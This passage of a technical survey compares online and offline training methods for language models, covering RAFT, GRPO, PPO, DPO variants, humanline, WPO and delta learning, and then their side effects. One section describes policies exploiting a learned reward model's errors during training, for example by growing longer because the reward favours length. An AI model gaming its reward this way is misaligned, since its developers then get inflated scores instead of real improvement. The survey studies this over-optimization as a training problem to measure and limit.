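In the first row, expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, but both took about a day. In GSM8K runs that started without written solutions, the researchers later reduced the number of samples per question from 96 to 4. Expert iteration then needed about as many total samples as PPO, and its accuracy fell by only a few points. They also found it crucial to restart from the pretrained model in every round rather than continue from the latest policy as RAFT does.

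Havrilla and colleagues think the methods performed similarly because neither explored much. Given 96 attempts at each problem, most models of the same size, either 7 or 13 billion parameters, solved a similar share of the problems. If training mainly helps a model produce solutions it can already find more reliably, training it on the correct ones may be enough.

They also point out that their reward was always reliable. With a learned reward model, PPO's clipping and KL penalty limit over-optimization, but expert iteration has no such protection. This could explain why expert iteration lagged so far behind PPO in Dubois and colleagues' experiments.

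### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found the closest match between training on filtered samples and GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from NuminaMath, which has about 860,000 problems. In each iteration of RAFT and GRPO, the current policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct answers.

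The comparison also included RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping, a limit on that ratio. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
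| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which adds a probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 95% on Llama, and it beat PPO on both. The clipping was essential, since adding the ratio alone made RAFT worse. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, but their table doesn't show the variation between training runs, so the 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO on Qwen may be noise.

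All the trained Qwen models at least doubled the starting accuracy, but part of this gain may come from learning to stop properly and state the answer clearly rather than from learning to reason. If so, the methods would share that part of the gain and look more alike than they are.

### An early lead, then a plateau

RAFT++ initially learned faster than GRPO, but its progress slowed noticeably around iteration 100, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's, meaning its answers became less varied. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on correct answers quickly narrows the range of answers the policy produces, which helps at first but leaves it with few new solutions to discover.

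To test this, they loosened the upper clipping limit on Llama. The original limit stopped increasing a token's probability once it had risen by 20%. The new one allowed 28%, which gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training. The result supports their explanation, but the looser limit also allows larger updates, which could have helped in other ways.

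Training on wrong answers seems to help keep a model's answers varied, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on wrong answers alone preserved this variety. Noise in the updates and the reuse of samples probably matter too, as in those experiments.

### Prompts with only wrong answers

Training on wrong answers can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1, so when every answer to a problem was wrong, plain REINFORCE made all of them less likely without reinforcing any alternative. On Llama, removing these problems from each batch greatly improved the training reward. Removing problems with only correct answers didn't help much, and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation added little.

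The researchers attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to this effect, because GRPO gives zero weight to any group whose answers are all wrong. RAFT avoids the problem by keeping only correct answers, which may be why it beat REINFORCE on Llama. But REINFORCE beat plain RAFT on Qwen.

Another result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Subtracting the mean reward for each problem also gives zero weight to groups with only wrong answers, so it should have brought the same benefit. In the experiment, it didn't improve the reward and made the policy drift further. Removing these problems did help REINFORCE, but it is less clear that this explains GRPO's success.

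The best version of REINFORCE removed problems whose answers were all correct or all wrong. It averaged 56.4% with Qwen and 28.5% with Llama, about the same as GRPO.

### Samples from the starting model alone

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a large gap between filtering and GRPO when training Qwen3-4B-Base to answer questions such as how many numbers in a range meet several conditions. The filtering runs sampled 192 answers per problem from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several epochs. GRPO generated new answers at each of its 300 updates. Both methods used LoRA, and the table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

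| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 from the mixed set that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so filtering brought little or no improvement, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for each set of problems and used a single untuned setting for GRPO. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods sampled 19,200 answers, so GRPO's advantage there doesn't come from more samples.

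The training data was biased toward easy problems, since hard problems made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but contributed only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. On hard test problems, accuracy rose from 29% to 58% with GRPO but stayed at or below 30% with filtering. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed this gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

The set of 73 problems was used to test whether GRPO's advantage comes from which problems it learns from. It excluded any problem for which the model's first eight answers were all correct or all wrong. Training on filtered samples did no better on this set, though the exclusion also removed 20 of the 34 hard problems.

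Chaudhry then ran three rounds of filtering on those 73 problems, with new samples before the second and third. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. Part of that gain may come from extra training, and testing the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's training on wrong answers, its more frequent sampling, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples on this set.

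This result is consistent with the close match on mathematics, where RAFT sampled from the current policy in every iteration and had far more problems to learn from. No run in this experiment refreshed the filtered samples as often as GRPO did. Tang and colleagues' best-of-2 loss also did well on shuffled data from an online run, but that data included responses from policies much better than the starting model.

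Chaudhry cites a 2026 study in which Lu and colleagues got the opposite result with models that process images and text. Supervised training on examples of suitable difficulty could beat GRPO on unfamiliar tests. However, those models trained on the dataset's correct labels rather than their own answers, so this wasn't filtering in the same sense.

### What the close results have in common

Training on filtered samples has matched reinforcement learning mainly on tasks where a program could check the answers. When Dubois and colleagues used a learned reward model, only best-of-n sampling came close to PPO, and training on the best-of-n outputs did not. A reliable reward matters more for filtering than for reinforcement learning because filtering trains the model on whatever samples score well, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

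The starting model also has to produce some good answers, since filtering can only train on answers sampled from the model. Its initial accuracy can be low. In two of Havrilla and colleagues' comparisons, the Llama 2 models started at 3 to 6% accuracy, and expert iteration roughly matched PPO in one and beat it in the other. A capable starting model isn't always enough, though. The one in Chaudhry's experiment could solve 98% of a sample of test problems within 64 attempts, but filtering barely improved it.

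Filtering does better when training is short because the policy still writes varied answers. Staying close to the reference policy should help for a similar reason, and it also keeps old samples closer to what the current policy would write, but the evidence that this helps is weaker. In the runs of Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO during the early iterations, even though it was moving away from its starting point faster.

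## When have fully offline methods matched online ones?

Filtering methods still need responses from the current policy. A fully offline method uses only responses collected before training, so it would save most of the generation time if it worked as well. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) matched an online baseline with offline training on a chat benchmark, after a correction for response length. Other studies improved offline training or made its data cheaper, but most compared one offline method or dataset with another, so they don't show whether online training would have done better.

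### Refreshing the reference policy instead of the responses

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss that needs only single responses marked good or bad. For the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses to UltraFeedback prompts before training, and a reward model selected the pairs. The online runs used prompts from the same source, the same reward model and about the same amount of data.

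Their "humanline" version of each loss makes two changes:

- At each update, after computing the loss but before changing the policy, it copies the policy into the reference. The reference therefore stays one update behind.
- It clips each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before computing the loss. Tokens whose probability has changed by more than a factor of about 4.5 since the last refresh then stop contributing to the update.

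The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

With the two changes, offline training did as well as ordinary online training. Online training with the same changes scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher, but each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these differences could be noise.

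Offline humanline DPO matches online DPO only with the length correction. Without it, online DPO won 23.0% of comparisons and offline humanline DPO won 20.2%. The uncorrected gap was larger for Gemma-2-27B, with win rates of 74.2% online and 61.4% offline, compared with 66.5% and 67.5% after correction.

Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and gradient limit for the online runs. They drew new responses only every 32 updates because doing so at every update gave worse results, so the baseline was semi-online. For GRPO, they kept only two of the eight responses sampled for each prompt, to match the offline data. They acknowledge that this doesn't use GRPO's full potential, so the comparison with DPO is more informative than the one with GRPO.

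The online runs also refreshed the reference policy every 32 updates, while the ordinary offline runs never did, so the gap between them combines the effects of new responses and a new reference. Most of humanline's improvement came from refreshing the reference, which suggests that the fixed reference caused part of the gap. A fixed reference can't explain every gap, because Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in all their chat runs and online DPO still did much better.

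Refreshing the reference model without clipping was not enough to match online training. Another scheme, which copied the policy into the reference just after an update, did much worse. But it also refreshed the reference far less often, so the order of copying and updating may not be the reason.

### Does the match come from how people perceive probability?

Liu and colleagues derived these changes from prospect theory, a model of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. If an outcome at least as good as a given one has probability $p$, people act as if the probability were

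$$\Omega(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, a 1% chance is perceived as about 6% and a 90% chance as about 70%. Liu and colleagues treat a response's log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ as the outcome and argue that training responses should follow the distribution that people perceive. Samples from the current policy come fairly close to this distribution, while responses from a much better or worse model can be far from it. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of sampling with this perceptual distortion.

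The experiments don't test this explanation directly. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive a language model's probabilities, and they assume that the distortion has the same shape as in experiments with money. Their method also worked on mathematics, where a program checks the answers and human perception seems irrelevant. A simpler explanation is that clipping prevents extreme updates, and refreshing the reference model keeps DPO's gradient from shrinking on pairs the model has already separated.

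The mathematics experiment was only partly offline, because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, generated new solutions every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse this way than when sampling at every update, but the humanline version matched the online accuracy of 59.3%. That version refreshed its reference model every 12 to 24 updates, because refreshing it at every update made the reward collapse.

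Good results also depended on how probable the training responses were under the starting model. Training on the least probable quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. In that quarter, the average log-probability per token was between −1.03 and −0.36, equivalent to a typical token probability of 36 to 70%.

However, the responses didn't have to come from the starting model. Llama-3-8B reached 26.3% when trained with humanline DPO on pairs written by Gemma-2-9B, slightly more than when trained on its own pairs. Gemma-2-27B matched online training only with the Gemma-2-9B pairs. With pairs from Llama-3-8B, it reached 56.3%, about 10 points less than with online training.

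When offline training matches online training, it saves a lot of time. Offline humanline GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, but less than a sixth as long as online GRPO. The difference from online GRPO would have been smaller if the online runs had overlapped generation with training.

### Learning from two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training can improve a model even when both responses in a pair are worse than what the model writes itself, because the model learns from the difference, or "delta", between them.

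This is clearest in a toy task where more bold headings count as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per response before training. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. The model learned to add headings and went far beyond either example, making nearly every word a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the number.

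Geng and colleagues then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of an open Llama-based model. Tülu 3's original preference data uses responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and scores from GPT-4o. In the new data, a small model wrote every chosen response, a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, and no judge scored them. The average in the table covers 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat.

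| Model or training data | Average | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 57.5 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.8 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 41.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before DPO | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
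| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data. Generating their responses took about 6% as much compute, and using them saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation. The recipe for Olmo 3, an open language model, later used the same idea.

Qwen 3B is weaker than Tülu on average, but it scored twice as high on MATH, so Tülu may have learned better mathematics from it. The IFEval result is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because Tülu gained 7.3 points there from a model that had scored 7.3 points below it.

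A proof for a simple classifier shows why this can work. The student and two teachers each have a weight vector, and the closer its direction is to the correct vector $\theta^*$, the more accurate the classifier. If the student learns to prefer the labels of the better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of the worse one, $\theta_r$, the average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

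Teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate have components along $\theta^*$ of about 0.59 and 0.31. The difference between the teachers therefore has a component of 0.28 along $\theta^*$, which is still the right direction for a student that is already 80% accurate. The teachers' errors also affect the update, but with many dimensions they rarely reinforce the student's own errors. With over 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student if training stops before the student learns too many of their errors.

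Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, Tülu's results improved as the quality gap between the two models' responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. But training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and it assigned lower probability to both responses. Tang and colleagues also got poor results when strong policies wrote both responses.

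This comparison used only fixed data from other models and had no online run. It therefore shows that cheap offline data can replace expensive offline data, but not that it can replace online training.

### Giving likely pairs more weight

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, try to imitate online sampling by changing how much each old pair counts. Suppose one kept sampling pairs from the current policy and discarded any that weren't in the dataset. Pairs that the policy was more likely to write would appear more often. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) approximates this by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, where

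$$w(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_v p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ is the current policy's probability for token $v$ at that position. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, so responses that resemble the policy's own get weights near 1 whether or not the policy is confident.

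Suppose the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every position. The denominator is 0.46, so a response made only of the most likely token gets a weight of 1.30, one made only of the second most likely gets 0.65, and one made only of the third gets 0.22. Averaging over tokens keeps these weights usable, because without it a 100-token response of the most likely token would count $2^{100}$ times as much as one of the second most likely.

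This weighting only roughly corrects for old data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction would divide the response's current probability by its probability under the policy that generated it. WPO leaves out that second probability but still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments. WPO also keeps DPO's relative margin, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes, so the chosen response can still become less likely.

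Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO using UltraFeedback response pairs written by other models. Over five runs, Mistral 7B's average length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 33.8% and 28.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained both Mistral and Llama-3 with WPO on responses sampled once from the starting model. Llama-3 did better with its own responses, while Mistral did slightly better with the outside pairs. They attribute this to the lower quality of Mistral's samples. They say WPO doesn't fully close the gap to on-policy training, and they did not compare it with a run that kept generating new responses.

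Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting them only by the probability of the chosen response was usually worse than ordinary DPO. The squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland may explain this, since it is strongest when training lowers the probability of responses that are already unlikely.

### Choosing a loss that keeps working

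Sometimes an offline run fails because of its loss function. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) compared the logistic loss used by DPO with a squared loss like IPO's. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on a fixed set of Reddit summary comparisons, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the results. At first, both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. With the logistic loss, summary quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss kept it near its peak.

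Their theory attributes the difference to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the policy moves away from the best fit. The trained policy's KL divergence from the best policy has an upper bound that, for small errors, is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{c}}$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the data covers the best policy, $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss after training and $c$ is the curvature. For the logistic loss with a gap $z$ between the log-ratios, the curvature is $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$. It starts at 0.25, but by the end of training the average gap was 73, which gives 0.00066 at $\beta=0.1$ and makes the bound about 19 times looser. The squared loss kept the average gap below 5, and its curvature is always 2.

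Agarwal and colleagues also tried removing the reference policy from the loss. This made the summaries slightly but consistently worse with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the versions with and without the reference policy both collapsed.

The experiments covered three values of $\beta$ for each method but had no online baseline. A comparison with online training could depend heavily on when the offline DPO run stops. Tang and colleagues used IPO with policies of the same size and still found that online training produced better summaries, so changing the loss doesn't remove the whole gap.

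### When outside responses are better than the model's own

Sun and colleagues found that fixed data beat newer samples for Phi-2 over two rounds of training. Its win rate started at 5.8% and reached 6.4% after two rounds on UltraFeedback responses, compared with 5.6% after two rounds on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with its own responses, with a win rate of 44.5% compared with 27.8% on the dataset. The models generated new responses only once per round, so Phi-2's result doesn't show that offline data would beat frequent sampling. Phi-2's gain was also less than one percentage point, on a chat benchmark where it lost nearly every comparison.

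Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most in their experiments. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding about rejected responses, because a response's quality and its probability under the policy are different properties.

Pan and colleagues also predict that new samples add little if DPO uses them only as rejected responses. If the chosen responses stay fixed, training should then approximate supervised learning on them. When every pair has equal weight, the gradient from the policy's own samples averages to zero, as Swamy and colleagues found for SPIN. In such a setup, better chosen responses could matter more than newer rejected ones.

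### Which conditions recur?

Several studies found that offline data works best when the model could plausibly have written it. Liu and colleagues got worse results from responses the model was unlikely to write, Zhou and colleagues improved DPO by giving such responses less weight, and Tang and colleagues found that data close to the starting policy helped most. But a different model can write the data, as the results with Gemma's responses show.

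The chosen response also has to be clearly better than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen response should be about as good as the model's own responses, but that improving it further made little difference. Pan and colleagues found a stronger benefit from improving the chosen response, so it is unclear at what point further improvement stops helping.

Preventing extreme log-ratios helped in two studies. One used a squared loss, and the other used clipping and a refreshed reference model. Two studies also found that responses from outside the model being trained can work better when the starting model is weak. Those two results are not fully independent, because both studies used fine-tuned Mistral 7B models and UltraFeedback.

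Other conditions each rest on a single study. Only Liu and colleagues tested a reference model that stays one update behind, and only Zhou and colleagues found that the rejected response's probability matters more than the chosen one's. Geng and colleagues derived their limit of 0.55 on the useful quality gap using one starting model and responses from one model family. Of these studies, only *Humanline* reports that fixed data matched a repeatedly sampled baseline across several losses, and only on AlpacaEval 2.0.

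## Which side effects differ between online and offline training?

Most of the comparisons so far measured how well a policy did on the task it was trained for. Training can also cause the policy to exploit flaws in the feedback (over-optimization), lose older skills or give less varied responses. Of these side effects, forgetting depends most clearly on where the training responses come from. Over-optimization occurs both online and offline, but for different reasons. Loss of diversity depends heavily on the reward and the strength of the KL penalty, and researchers have hardly measured it in offline runs.

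### How online training finds a reward model's errors

During online training, the policy keeps generating responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model scores some of them too highly, and the next update makes those more likely. Just selecting the highest-scoring sample can also make overscored responses more common. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw that always earns the top score. The best of 16 samples then has the flaw 15% of the time, and the best of 64 has it 47% of the time.

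Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimized against that second model, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

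where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. If $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times its value at the peak.

In newer chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, responses generally grew longer over time in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model favored length. Choosing checkpoints by length-adjusted reward corrects for this flaw but not for the reward model's others. The policies' length-corrected win rates still rose far above the starting model's, so a policy can improve while exploiting a reward model.

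### Why offline training over-optimizes too

Offline DPO over-optimizes even though it doesn't score new text with a reward model and so can't find that model's errors by sampling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. For all three losses, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data.

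The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other two losses, and with the largest model it over-optimized little or not at all. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that summaries collapsed under DPO's logistic loss but not under a squared loss. How quickly offline training over-optimizes therefore depends partly on the loss.

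The formula above also fits these offline win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The fit doesn't show that the cause is the same, since a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many responses whose probabilities the data doesn't constrain. A policy can fit the data as well as possible and still mostly write responses that no rater has seen, as in the earlier example of two policies with the same DPO loss.

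One experiment tested for this drift in a small decision problem where a policy chooses one of three actions at each step. The dataset contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. After supervised training on the preferred sequence, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. The policy was a small recurrent network, so the drift isn't specific to large language models.

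A developer can't detect this over-optimization from ordinary training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward had a clear relationship with its win rate. To know when to stop an offline run, a developer therefore has to sample responses from its checkpoints and judge them. A length penalty changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse.

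None of this makes offline training safer. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell with both online and offline training, and the online policies were generally better at the same KL divergence. But that study and the Pythia runs used small models from 2024 or earlier, and no comparable curves exist for offline training of newer, larger models.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

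In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. Because the learning rate and other settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

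With GRPO, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised training could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only by losing older skills. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a large loss of older skills.

Of the measurements tested, the best predictor of forgetting across training methods was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the starting model $\pi_0$ on prompts from the new task. For the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

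In a smaller, cleaner experiment, a network first learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. It then trained only to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The same KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%.

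Many policies solve this task perfectly, and some are much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose the starting network answers an even image with "2" 15% of the time, "4" 5% of the time and odd digits otherwise. The closest perfect policy keeps the ratio between the correct answers, giving "2" 75% of the time and "4" 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting network is $\log 5\approx1.61$. Supervised training on labels that are always "4" produces an equally accurate policy, but with a KL divergence of $\log 20\approx3.00$.

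Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting policy, $\pi_0$. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which isn't true of neural networks. It also measures closeness by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the reverse of the divergence that best predicted forgetting, although on the digits task this direction predicted it nearly as well, at 93%.

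The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when the researchers used supervised training on the closest perfect labels they had calculated for the digits. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depends on which responses a model learns to produce, and sampling from the current policy is one way to keep those responses close to what the model already does.

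### Fresh samples or negative gradients?

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the model learns from its own responses (on-policy samples), and training makes bad responses less likely (a negative gradient). Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions. To test a negative gradient without on-policy samples, they used SimPO, a preference loss that has no reference policy.

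| Method | On-policy samples | Negative gradient | Forgetting at similar new-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little |
| REINFORCE on correct answers only | Yes | No | Little |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Much more |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Much more |

The on-policy methods also stayed much closer to the starting model. This suggests that the source of the samples is the cause, but the comparison between the two on-policy methods is weak evidence because their average updates should be similar anyway with fresh samples. The comparison between SimPO and supervised training is more informative, but it covers one task and one model. SimPO's incorrect responses also came from an outside model, so the test can't distinguish the effect of old samples from the effect of another model's samples.

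*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with larger models and different tasks. Its supervised runs trained on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the gain in accuracy on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
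|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

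REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in most cases but forgot almost as little, so GRPO's way of weighting responses doesn't explain why it preserves old skills. GRPO also preserved Llama's chat ability. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training on the arithmetic puzzles, 42.0% after training on them with GRPO, and 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning.

The two papers differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on general knowledge, training on its own filtered answers led to a KL divergence of 39 and a drop of 34.6 points. Training on answers from the 70B model led to a higher divergence, 48, but a smaller drop, 28.9 points. GRPO led to a divergence of only 4 and almost no drop.

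The result for the model's own answers is surprising given the theory in *RL's Razor*. Among all distributions that give only correct answers, the one closest to the starting model is the distribution of correct answers sampled from that model, so training on them should cause little forgetting. The measured divergence of 39 suggests that supervised training moved the model well past this distribution, perhaps by overfitting a fixed set of at most five answers per prompt. Overfitting would also explain why generating new answers every epoch helped.

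### What these tests leave out

Both papers mainly compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. SimPO is the only offline preference method in either, and neither tests offline DPO, whose reference policy might keep the trained model closer to the starting model. Their results make it plausible that online preference training causes less forgetting than offline training, but don't establish it.

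On-policy sampling doesn't always prevent forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train a Llama model on mathematics and then on chat. The chat training reduced its accuracy on Math500 from 58.7% to 33.3%, below the original model's 47.4%. Training on mathematics after chat improved performance on both. The chat stage used a learned reward model and a weak KL penalty, while the mathematics stage used a verifier, so the reward and the settings may matter as much as the source of the samples.

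*The Choice of Divergence* also reports severe forgetting in reinforcement learning with a verifier, both without a KL penalty and with the usual reverse KL. The simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests one possible reason. In that simulation, even the reverse KL started to damage the old skill when the new behavior was far from anything the policy already did.

### The entropy that the offline run couldn't show

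The entropy of a next-token prediction is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if one of them has 99%. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy fell substantially with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, while average response length stayed stable. Adding an entropy reward to the DPO objective didn't reliably keep entropy steady. Entropy fell less on chat, and the researchers think this may be because a learned reward model gives more gradual scores.

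Entropy didn't fall in the offline run, but the researchers measured it on the training responses, all of which the starting model had written. Those responses would have been the same even if the policy had become much narrower. There is some reason to expect that it did, because Ren and Sutherland found that offline DPO concentrated probability on the most likely tokens. A fair comparison would measure entropy on responses sampled from the final policies of both the online and offline runs.

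An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared PPO with supervised training on LLaMA 7B but also did not include an offline preference method. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The PPO model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, although a measure of how often they contradicted one another showed no clear difference.

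PPO's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Choosing the best of 16 samples with the same reward model didn't reduce variety across posts, so that loss can't come from the reward model alone. A stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post even more alike, although one would expect it to preserve variety. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures work best on short texts.

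### Must KL-regularized training lose diversity?

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the best policy under the standard objective can be diverse or narrow, depending on the rewards and on $\beta$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that it can't collapse. This guarantees little in practice, because those probabilities can be negligibly small.

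*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy somewhat. This trade-off is worthwhile when the starting model is already capable, but a weak model may need to move further from its starting point than the penalty allows.

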